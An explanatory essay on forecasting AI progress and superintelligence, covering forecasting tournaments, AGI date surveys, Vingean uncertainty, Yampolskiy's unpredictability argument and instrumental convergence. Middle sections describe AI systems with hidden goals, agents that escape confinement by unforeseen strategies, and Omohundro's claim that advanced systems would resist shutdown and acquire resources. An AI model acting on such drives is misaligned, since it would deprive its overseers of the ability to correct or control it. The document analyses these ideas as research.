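| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong about all four results, so they are not independent failures. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times higher and the specialists' was 60 times higher. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists'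 was $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Even so, there was no sign that expert judgement improved much on extrapolation.

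The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of problems soon after the survey closed.

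Progress expected to take five years had apparently happened in weeks, but the set contained only 15 problems. According to a comment under the Institute's article, GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. A model that solves five of 15 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 per cent. The experts still look too cautious, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

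In April and May 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from the 1.5 hours AI could manage when the survey began. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had finished, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about 216 days. That is slower than all three doubling times METR had published in January for its 50 per cent horizon, including 196 days for the period since 2019, so the experts were in effect forecasting a slowdown.

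Other one-year forecasts have a mixed record. State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. By its own count, the 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025 include 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Being right half the time about unlikely events would be very good forecasting, but these predictions don't come with probabilities, so the score can't show whether the writers were overconfident.

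### A scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027* made the opposite error to the panels and overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might progress from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

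At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The start and end of 2027 are 21 and 33 months after the scenario's publication, and dividing these by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months.

The figure depends on how the graders combined their results. When they averaged within categories of prediction first, they got 58 to 66 per cent. When they weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent, although *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls this the worse indicator. At 75 per cent, the takeoff would end around December 2028 instead of mid-2029. The graders also expect growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI research speeds up enough to compensate.

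In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and their market value was roughly on track. The weakest result was for how much AI speeds up programming. AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Part of the apparent shortfall therefore came from a wrong starting value. The scenario was too fast overall, but on revenue it was much closer to events than a forecast of no acceleration would have been.

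### Why dates for general AI are different

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do, lack the fixed definition, recent trend and quick result that a forecast of a test score a year ahead has. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such AI exists.

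The panel's widely quoted date of 2050 is the experts' median, assuming the event happens at all. Superforecasters gave 2047. On the same assumption, the median expert's probability was 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. For someone who sees an 80 per cent chance of the event ever happening, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which puts the date in the late 2050s.

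*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Almost all the forecasts predicted much less progress than the heads of AI companies did.

The wording of a question can also hide how uncertain forecasters are. The Institute described three possible speeds of AI progress and asked what share of panellists would choose each one in December 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the Institute reported these shares as probabilities. An answer of 30 per cent for the slow option is a prediction of how many panellists will choose it, not of how likely slow progress is. A forecaster would give that answer whether they were 51 or 99 per cent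 sure of it.

The dates that AI researchers give in surveys can depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, the research group to which Grace belongs, asks authors at leading AI conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2060 in its 2022 survey, 2047 in its 2023 survey and 2042 in a later round. But in the 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked other researchers when all occupations would become fully automatable, and their median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two questions should have had similar answers, but the medians were 69 years apart.

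On Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, the predicted date moved later. At the end of 2024 the median for its "first general AI system" was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032, even though measured progress had sped up in between. Both forecasts put the event six to seven years away. A forecaster who assumed the same chance of AGI in every year, and learned nothing from the years that passed, would also keep moving the date later. The shift may be partly due to the question's criteria, which also require the system to assemble a complicated model car. Better scores on programming tests don't mean that AI is much closer to doing that.

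Accuracy on short-term forecasts has not so far shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions, which covered the first three years, and their forecasts of risks by 2100. This could change after 2030, when more of the tournament's questions come due.

AI's effects are even harder to forecast. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters on the panel raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. They had seen nine months of progress in AI systems, but nobody could yet observe the effects they were rating.

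### Modelling the causes of progress

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, in some way the trend ignores, and asking whether the trend would have survived. They think Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Hanson's sequence of growth periods did worse on this test, because it requires the industrial revolution to have been more or less inevitable. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined well-known cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and concluded that models predict better than experts' unaided judgement.

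A causal model forecasts AI progress from the factors that drive it, rather than by extending a curve. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes one with three stages, built by the group behind *AI 2027*. AI first automates programming, then the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and then improves itself in an intelligence explosion, which the model represents with equations. The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using for programming.

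Unlike a fitted line, such a model can account for an expected change, such as slower growth in computing power, but someone has to supply a number for each cause. The original version used METR's time horizons to work out how much computing power and algorithmic progress an automated coder would need, so it still depended on the trend line. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because METR had revised its measurements.

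By August the group had improved its model and evidence, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. The speed-up from AI remains one of the model's weakest inputs. In a discussion of the *AI 2027* grading, a reader pointed out that users of Claude Opus 4.6 had reported speed-ups of 30 to 700 per cent. The group cannot reliably use its model to forecast when AI will take over if it cannot measure how much AI adds to research today.

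### Forecasting with an "if"

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. This helps to locate a disagreement. Suppose two people both think rapid economic change is 80 per cent likely if AI automates research, and 10 per cent likely otherwise. One gives automation a 20 per cent chance and the other 70 per cent. Their overall forecasts are then

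0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24 per cent

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59 per cent

They seem to disagree about economics, but they disagree only about automation, and they will agree once they know whether it has happened.

METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. In it, 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters predicted how much progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if AI systems achieved certain hypothetical test results. A government could use such forecasts to decide in advance which test result should prompt it to act.

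The method needs conditions precise enough for everyone to recognise when they are met. If a condition is never met, nobody can score the forecasts that depended on it, so forecasters get even less practice than usual. Readers can also easily mistake a conditional forecast for a claim about causes. Suppose a forecast says that the economy will change if AI passes a certain test. It could be correct because AI passes only if companies have spent heavily on computers, and that spending changes the economy by itself. A government that blocked AI from passing the test would then not necessarily prevent the change.

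### Plans that do not depend on one forecast

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, described a method called robust decision-making. Analysts using it look for plans that do tolerably well in many possible futures, instead of the best plan for the most likely one. They build a computer model, run each plan through a large number of futures and calculate its regret in each, meaning how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. They then look for the futures in which a promising plan fails, change the plan and run it again.

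The following example uses invented costs to compare three plans for safeguards against an intelligence explosion. Each cell gives a plan's total cost, including any damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | No explosion | Slow explosion | Fast explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all safeguards now | 40 (40) | 40 (0) | 40 (0) | 40 |
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (20) | 100 (60) | 60 |
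| Prepare now, build on warning | 5 (5) | 45 (5) | 60 (20) | 20 |

The third plan is close to the best in all three futures, though it isn't the best in any of them. We can see this without estimating how likely an explosion is. Lempert, Popper and Bankes reached a similar result for economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Every fixed policy they tried failed badly in some futures, but a policy whose targets governments could relax if costs rose too high did reasonably well in most futures.

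Robust decision-making still requires a model that can predict each plan's results, and people who agree on how to value them. It is also sensitive to which futures the analysts include. Suppose they add an explosion so fast that the warning comes too late, which Li and colleagues found could happen if progress arrives in large steps. Building all the safeguards now would still cost 40, and waiting would cost 100. The plan that had looked safest, preparing and then waiting for a warning, would cost 105. Its regret of 65 would now be the largest of the three.

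## Can people predict what a mind smarter than their own will do?

To compare plans, analysts need some idea of how each would turn out, which is harder to predict when the outcome depends on the decisions of a mind more capable than theirs. Vinge first met this problem as a writer. He planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence and submitted something similar to a magazine. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter, in which the editor, John Campbell, wrote, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

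A later argument, meant to prove Campbell right, shows only that people cannot foresee every decision of a superior mind. They may still be able to foresee the results of those decisions, but usually only if they know what the mind is trying to achieve.

### The event horizon argument

The case for the event horizon school, in the short form that LessWrong gives it, has two premises and a conclusion:

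1. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence too.
2. No human being is a superintelligence.
3. Therefore no human being can always predict what a superintelligence will do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends on the word "always". A person who cannot predict every decision may still predict most of them, or predict the result without predicting any of the steps. The argument would need a different first premise to support Vinge's stronger claim that everything beyond the singularity is unknowable. It would have to assume that only a superintelligence can predict anything at all about a superintelligence, which is false even for chess.

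### Predicting the winner but not the moves

If you could predict every move IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that programmers who write a program that plays better than they do can no longer predict its exact moves without a machine's help. But Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and the better they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win.

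Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for people's state of mind when they try to predict what a smarter mind will do. As they become more convinced that the mind is better than theirs at something, they become less confident about its next action and more confident about the final result.

Chess ratings put numbers on the second half of this. Under the Elo system, if two players' ratings differ by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

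E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The table adds the stronger player's chance of winning a six-game match outright, on the simplifying assumption that no game ends in a draw.

| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning a six-game match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 34% |
| 58 | 0.58 | 51% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 85% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 99% |
| 800 | 0.99 | over 99.99% |

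Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can still use this table to forecast results. The forecast improves as the gap between the players widens, and the result of a match is easier to predict than that of a single game.

*Chess and Informatics* records that Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. The table includes a 58-point row because the formula gives a score of 3.5 out of 6 for a gap of that size. Six games are too few to measure the gap well, but if it was 58 points, Deep Blue had only about an even chance of winning the match outright. The match is therefore a poor example for writers who argue that people can predict the outcome. A small advantage makes the moves hard to predict without making the winner easy to predict. When two superhuman players of equal strength meet, an onlooker can predict neither the moves nor the winner.

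You can know more about how a chess game will end than about the moves that will produce that ending. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves in every position, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both players, yet you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because you interpret their surprising moves differently. A move you thought unlikely is probably stronger than you realized if Deep Blue makes it, but probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. Your forecast of the result therefore contains information that is missing from your forecasts of the moves, and you can't work it out from them because you lack the computing power to follow every line of play.

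Vingean uncertainty disappears in very simple games. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses already knows the best moves, so no superintelligence could play it better.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents the event horizon argument as a formal impossibility result. It claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. Yampolskiy argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

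Someone can predict a decision without being able to make it themselves, but the proof treats these as the same ability. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. With its program on paper and enough time, a person could correctly work out its next move by hand without being any better at chess. At one position a second, they would need more than six years to reproduce each second of its search. The proof therefore needs the extra condition that the prediction come in time to be useful and without help from a comparable machine.

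With that condition added, the proof works, but it applies to any two minds of unequal ability. A club player, for example, can't consistently predict a grandmaster's moves. The proof therefore can't show that prediction fails at a special point in history.

Yampolskiy also suggests using the difference in intelligence between an agent and an observer to estimate how much the agent will surprise the observer. RandomBlue is a counterexample. It plays far worse than Deep Blue, but the observer finds its individual moves just as hard to predict, so unpredictability is not evidence of intelligence.

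He supports the proof with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Programmers can still sometimes establish how one particular program behaves, especially if they wrote it with that check in mind.

Yampolskiy claims less than his abstract might suggest. He accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and he cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some automata, the only way to find the exact pattern is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of these automata by grouping cells into blocks and ignoring the detail.

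His conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible goes beyond the proof, because safety depends on outcomes and the proof concerns only actions. A chess program connected only to a chessboard can surprise its owner on every move without endangering anyone. Vinge, however, thought people could not restrict a superintelligence that tightly and still find it useful.

### Knowing what the machine wants

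These predictions are easy in chess because the rules define winning, so everyone knows what a chess program is for. If Deep Blue had had a hidden goal, such as losing or arranging its pawns in a pattern, an onlooker who relied on its rating would have been confidently wrong. A forecaster who is mistaken about a machine's goal does worse as the machine becomes more capable, because it is then more likely to achieve its actual goal.

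Deep Blue's developers wrote its goals into the program, but developers of current AI systems train them to do well on some measure, and the systems may end up pursuing something else. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) warns that an AI system may form goals "only very indirectly related to its training objective". It gives the example of GPT-4, which was trained to generate text and acquired many abilities its developers had neither intended nor predicted. The example concerns abilities rather than goals, but it shows that developers cannot tell what training has produced from the training objective alone.

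Even a correctly stated goal may be too vague to support a forecast. Yampolskiy gives the example of a system whose purpose is to "make the world better". *Keep the Future Human* adds that "what we want" means different things for a system that obeys one user and one that acts in the interest of humanity. To predict much about what a system would do, forecasters would need to know which kind it was and how it resolved conflicts between people.

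Chess is also misleading because nobody can win by a method outside its rules, whereas in the real world a superior mind may know facts that people do not. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, called an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win with strategies that people could not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Blocking every plan people could think of would not confine such an agent, because it could use one they had missed.

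### Means that suit almost any goal

People may be able to make some predictions about a smarter mind without knowing its goal. If explorers found a giant alien machine and had no idea what it was for, they could still infer from its metal pipes that its makers wanted something hard that would keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to move electricity efficiently. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate ones.

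In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that unless designers took steps to prevent it, almost any advanced system with goals would try to improve itself, protect itself, keep its goals from changing and acquire resources. For instance, a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off because it can't win games when it is off. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list and combined it with the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On his view, people may be unable to guess a superintelligence's final goal but can still guess that it will seek energy, materials and freedom from interference.

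A simple model explains the prediction. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one outcome, and the right door leads to a room where the agent can choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the probability that it takes the right door is three in four. If the room offers 99 outcomes, the probability is 99 per cent, so an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences can be almost sure that it will keep its options open.

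The model's prediction assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. But training does not pick goals at random, and it might favour a goal that lies behind the left door. A system whose only goal is to finish a small task within the hour has little use for a power station that takes five years to build.

Recent philosophical work has narrowed the claim. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study how rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave. He found that they would lean towards leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and keeping more choices for later, but found no such tendency for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney concluded that the claim about power contains some truth but may be of limited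 use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about what it wants. He thought the claim was more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Yampolskiy goes much further in the other direction, claiming that all instrumental goals reduce to one drive to become as intelligent as possible. This claim is hard to reconcile with the example of the small task that takes an hour. Instrumental convergence is better evidence about how very capable agents with large, open-ended goals will behave than about how AI in general will behave.

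### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

People can use physics to predict some limits on a smarter mind, whatever its goals. No signal travels faster than light, so a machine with parts on opposite sides of the Earth must wait about 67 milliseconds for a message to travel between them along the surface. A reply to a question sent to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than eight years to arrive.

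Computing also requires a minimum amount of energy. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. All the electricity the world generates could therefore power the erasure of at most about 10³³ bits a second at that temperature. Colder machines would use less energy per bit, and machines that avoid erasing information could in principle escape the limit. The limit rules out infinite computing power, but it is far too loose to help a government forecast what will happen.

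Chaos sets a tighter limit on what a superintelligence could itself foresee. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the starting point grows roughly exponentially. *Limits of the Technological Singularity (2020)* illustrates this with the equation

x(t) = x(t−1)² − 1.9

starting at 0.5 and advancing one step a second. If the starting value is off by a ten-billionth, a forecast holds for about 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more accurately extends the forecast to only 74 seconds. Each tenfold improvement buys roughly four more seconds, because the error has to grow by a further factor of ten before it spoils the forecast. Even an error as small as the Planck length, below which measurement may have no meaning, would extend the forecast to only about three times its original length. Studies of weather forecasting have found a similar limit of about 15 or 16 days for local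 weather, however good the data.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* infers from such results that superintelligent machines may plan only slightly better than people. The inference is weak, because an agent doesn't have to predict a system far ahead to control it. A sailor can't tell where each gust will come from but still reaches the harbour by correcting the course. The same study tested the chess program Stockfish on 100 half-played games and found that, once the program had searched about half a million positions, doubling the search changed its chosen move only about 5 per cent of the time. But the study also notes that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, decisively beat Stockfish in a match of 1,000 games, so diminishing returns from one method don't show how good a better method could be.

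Nobody can say where x in the chaotic equation will be after ten minutes, but it will certainly be between −2 and 2. Someone with poor instruments can predict that range as well as a superintelligence can.

All these limits hold only if current physics is right where it matters. A tenth-century scholar could not have listed what was possible in the twentieth century, and people now may be similarly mistaken about what is possible. The assumption is safer in some fields than in others. Chemists know enough to be confident that no intelligence will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, but nobody understands human psychology well enough to rule out new ways of persuading people.

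### The exchange of 1998

Most of these objections to the event horizon argument appeared in one debate. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that discussions of the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open email discussion followed in September 1998.

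Bostrom wanted to separate the unpredictability claim from the claims that superintelligence was coming and that progress would be very fast. He pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, because it implies that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, or has any reason to try to make the singularity go well. He also predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour.

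Bostrom also thought people might predict the outcome in more detail from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence. Barring a serious mistake, it would share those values and rearrange the world to fit them, so the future would settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, which Bostrom called attractors in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. This argument replaces the problem of predicting a superior mind with the more familiar problem of predicting human politics. But it depends on builders being able to give a machine the values they intend, which is now in doubt. Bostrom added that even someone who knew which values would prevail might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

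The physicist Michael Nielsen accepted that predictions might become much less reliable, but he thought researchers could still rule out some possible futures. In 1982, for example, physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only principles known since the 1920s, so existing knowledge had implied this limit on all future technology for half a century before anyone noticed it.

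Hanson attacked the analogy with goldfish, arguing that they fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, not because they are lower on a scale of intelligence. People have general language and several sciences of the mind, so a superior mind could explain itself to them, at least in outline. Groups can also handle problems too complex for one person. He thought the future became gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looked, with no point beyond which prediction was impossible.

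This is a good reply to the claim that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one to the claim that they would be unpredictable. A club chess player can understand each of a grandmaster's moves once a commentator has explained it, and still fail to predict the next one. Understanding a smarter mind's actions only after they happen would likewise be of little use to people who had to prepare for them.

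Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favoured the strong version of his claim, but he defended only the milder one and increasingly found a more level-headed picture plausible. In that picture, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one but draw on an extraordinarily good unconscious intuition, and people could imagine such a creature fairly easily. He also thought that speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death if the transition were slow, which makes little sense if nobody can learn anything from such speculation.

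### A difference of kind or of degree?

Even before computers, people could not foresee their future. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used this point to argue against theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have discovered the laws of history. Mises Wire and *Historical Laws*, a review of the book, summarise his argument similarly: the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and nobody can predict that growth by rational or scientific methods, so nobody can predict the course of history.

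Popper's argument depends mainly on its second premise, and the support for that premise resembles the event horizon argument. Someone who could state next century's discoveries in full would already have made them, just as someone who could state Deep Blue's moves could already play them. The two arguments also have the same weakness. Popper's reasoning rules out knowing in advance what a discovery will contain, but not roughly when it will come or what it will do. Farmer and Lafond's tests showed that people can forecast the cost of a technology reasonably well without knowing which inventions will bring it down. The growth of knowledge also depends partly on money, wars and the number of scientists, which forecasters can predict to some extent.

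If Popper was right, people already live with the kind of ignorance that the event horizon argument describes, and faster discovery would only reduce how far ahead they can predict. Hanson took this view in 1998. He wrote that most people would accept that minds and societies might become unimaginable over a billion years, and that Vinge differed mainly in expecting this within a few years.

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind that runs very fast, from strong superhumanity, a mind that differs from ours in more than speed. A mind that ran a million times faster than a human one would do a century of thinking in about 53 minutes. Its discoveries would come too quickly for anyone to follow, but a person with enough time could understand each of them, so the difference would be one of degree. To illustrate strong superhumanity, Vinge used the example of a dog's mind, which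 would not produce any human insight even if it ran at high speed for a thousand years.

Another participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested in the posts by Finney and colleagues that the singularity was only a horizon, which moves back as people approach it and become more intelligent. Vinge agreed that it would look like that to someone who became superhuman, but he kept the word "singularity" because he doubted that such a person would remain the same person. He noted that a child develops from an embryo without a break, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely improved its view. The horizon does not move back for people whose intelligence stays the same.

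A difference in goals might matter more than speed or depth. Nobody in 1900 could have described penicillin, but anyone could have predicted that doctors in 2000 would want to cure infections and that people would pay them to do it. Forecasts of human history rely on such shared wants, and so do Bostrom's attractors. If AI systems made most discoveries and decided how to use them, and had goals that people had not chosen and could not recognise, forecasters could no longer rely on shared wants, even if the systems were no more intelligent than the people who built them.

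## Does a rapid takeoff widen the range of possible futures or narrow it?

A rapid takeoff would probably widen the range of outcomes forecasters must consider beforehand, but it could narrow the range left afterwards. If nobody knows what goals the most capable AI systems will have, a forecast made today has to allow for both human extinction and extraordinary wealth. The actual outcome might then last so long that the distant future would become easier to predict than the next century is now.

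### What "wider" means

A range of futures can be wide because the outcomes are far apart or because there are many of them. In the table below, one forecaster thinks annual economic growth will take one of ten equally likely values, evenly spaced from 1 to 3 per cent. Another thinks collapse, 3 per cent growth and 30 per cent growth are equally likely.

| | Ten growth rates | Three growth outcomes |
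|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy after 25 years, compared with today | 1.3 to 2.1 times | almost nothing, 2.1 times or 706 times |
| Number of distinct outcomes | 10 | 3 |
| Entropy | 3.3 bits | 1.6 bits |

Entropy measures how much information a forecaster lacks. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

When n outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which outcome is true. The second forecast is far more spread out but has half the entropy. A government would have fewer cases to consider but would find them much harder to plan for.

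Entropy also depends on which differences the forecaster counts. If "collapse" covers a hundred equally likely kinds of disaster and the forecaster lists them separately, the entropy of the second forecast rises from 1.6 to 3.8 bits, exceeding that of the first. Spread doesn't have this problem, but it requires a scale such as national income. Many differences between futures, such as who governs and by what values, have no natural scale.

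### Why acceleration could widen the range

A rapid takeoff could widen the range of possible futures by magnifying small early differences. Suppose two companies improve their AI at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every two months, the same lead makes it 8 times as capable. Small accidents, such as who hired a particular researcher, could then decide which company dominates.

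Hyperbolic growth magnifies a lead even more. If the leader's simple hyperbola reaches infinity in 12 months and the follower's in 18, the leader is now at 1.5 times the follower's level. After 11 months, when the leader has one month left and the follower has seven, the leader is at 7 times the follower's level.

These calculations assume that the follower can't copy the leader. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release AI capable of advanced AI research. Half expected companies to keep it to themselves, and a fifth expected them to release it. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors. Other researchers thought companies would need the revenue from selling access, and a few doubted that anyone could keep such methods secret for long, because employees change jobs, spies steal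 secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. A lead also shrinks if both companies are on S-curves with the same ceiling. The follower eventually catches up, so the lead matters only if the leader uses it to gain something permanent.

A second reason is that more powerful technology makes more outcomes possible. In 1900 no government could have destroyed most of the world's large cities in a day, but by the 1960s two could. AI that sped up biology could likewise lead to both new cures and new weapons. But people can also use technology to rule outcomes out. Vaccination ended smallpox, and with it the regular epidemics that people in 1900 would have expected to continue. More powerful technology widens the range only if people, or AI systems, don't use it to prevent extreme outcomes.

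A faster takeoff also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law. In that time, AI systems will become 4 times as capable if their capability doubles every year, and about 4,000 times as capable if it doubles every two months.

A simple model shows how correction limits the range. Let x be how far events have moved from the course people want, and suppose a random shock of typical size 1 hits every year. If people undo half of any deviation each year, then

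x(t) = 0.5x(t−1) + shock

and the typical deviation never exceeds about 1.15, however many years pass. If nobody corrects anything, the shocks accumulate, and after 25 years the typical deviation is 5. A takeoff that packed 25 years' worth of shocks into a few months would leave society closer to the second case.

In 2005, Vinge was hopeful about a takeoff that lasted years, but thought a hard one could come as suddenly as an avalanche and was "quite possibly beyond any rational planning". A hard takeoff might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. He hoped people who used technology to enhance their intelligence could keep up for longer. AI systems might also help people find and correct mistakes faster, but only if people could trust those systems.

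Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom raised the worry that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. They mostly agreed on the path up to that point, from coding assistants to systems that develop AI on their own, but their predictions diverged after that.

### How wide are the published forecasts?

*Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, by Wynne and Derr, includes a benign singularity and human extinction in a chart published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in 2025. The chart shows American output per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. In one, output continues to grow at its historical rate of about 1.9 per cent a year. In another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth for a decade, which makes people a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050. In the other two, output shoots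 upwards with the singularity or falls to zero with extinction. Wynne and Derr labelled these two paths hypothetical and saw little evidence for giving either much weight. The chart doesn't give probabilities, so its range shows the outcomes people discuss rather than what the bank expects.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) drew a similar chart for the whole world. They worked out the growth rate implied by each of five studies and extended it to 2050. The results range from an intelligence explosion to extinction, with more ordinary growth in between. Much of the gap comes from different starting assumptions. The highest forecasts are based on the assumption that AI comes to match people at almost all intellectual work and then improves itself, while the lowest are based only on what recent models can do.

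Ranges compiled from economists' estimates have the same problem. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI would add from 0.1 to 30 per cent to annual growth over the next decade. It contrasts Daron Acemoglu's projection of a 0.71 per cent productivity gain over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, which include growth of 18 per cent a year. Both could be right, because Acemoglu estimated the effect of automating a limited set of tasks, whereas Korinek explored what would happen if AI could do nearly all of them.

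Official scenarios cover a wide range too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes four scenarios for 2030 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which drew on expert opinion and published evidence. Each comes with a historical parallel:

- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960.
- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones.
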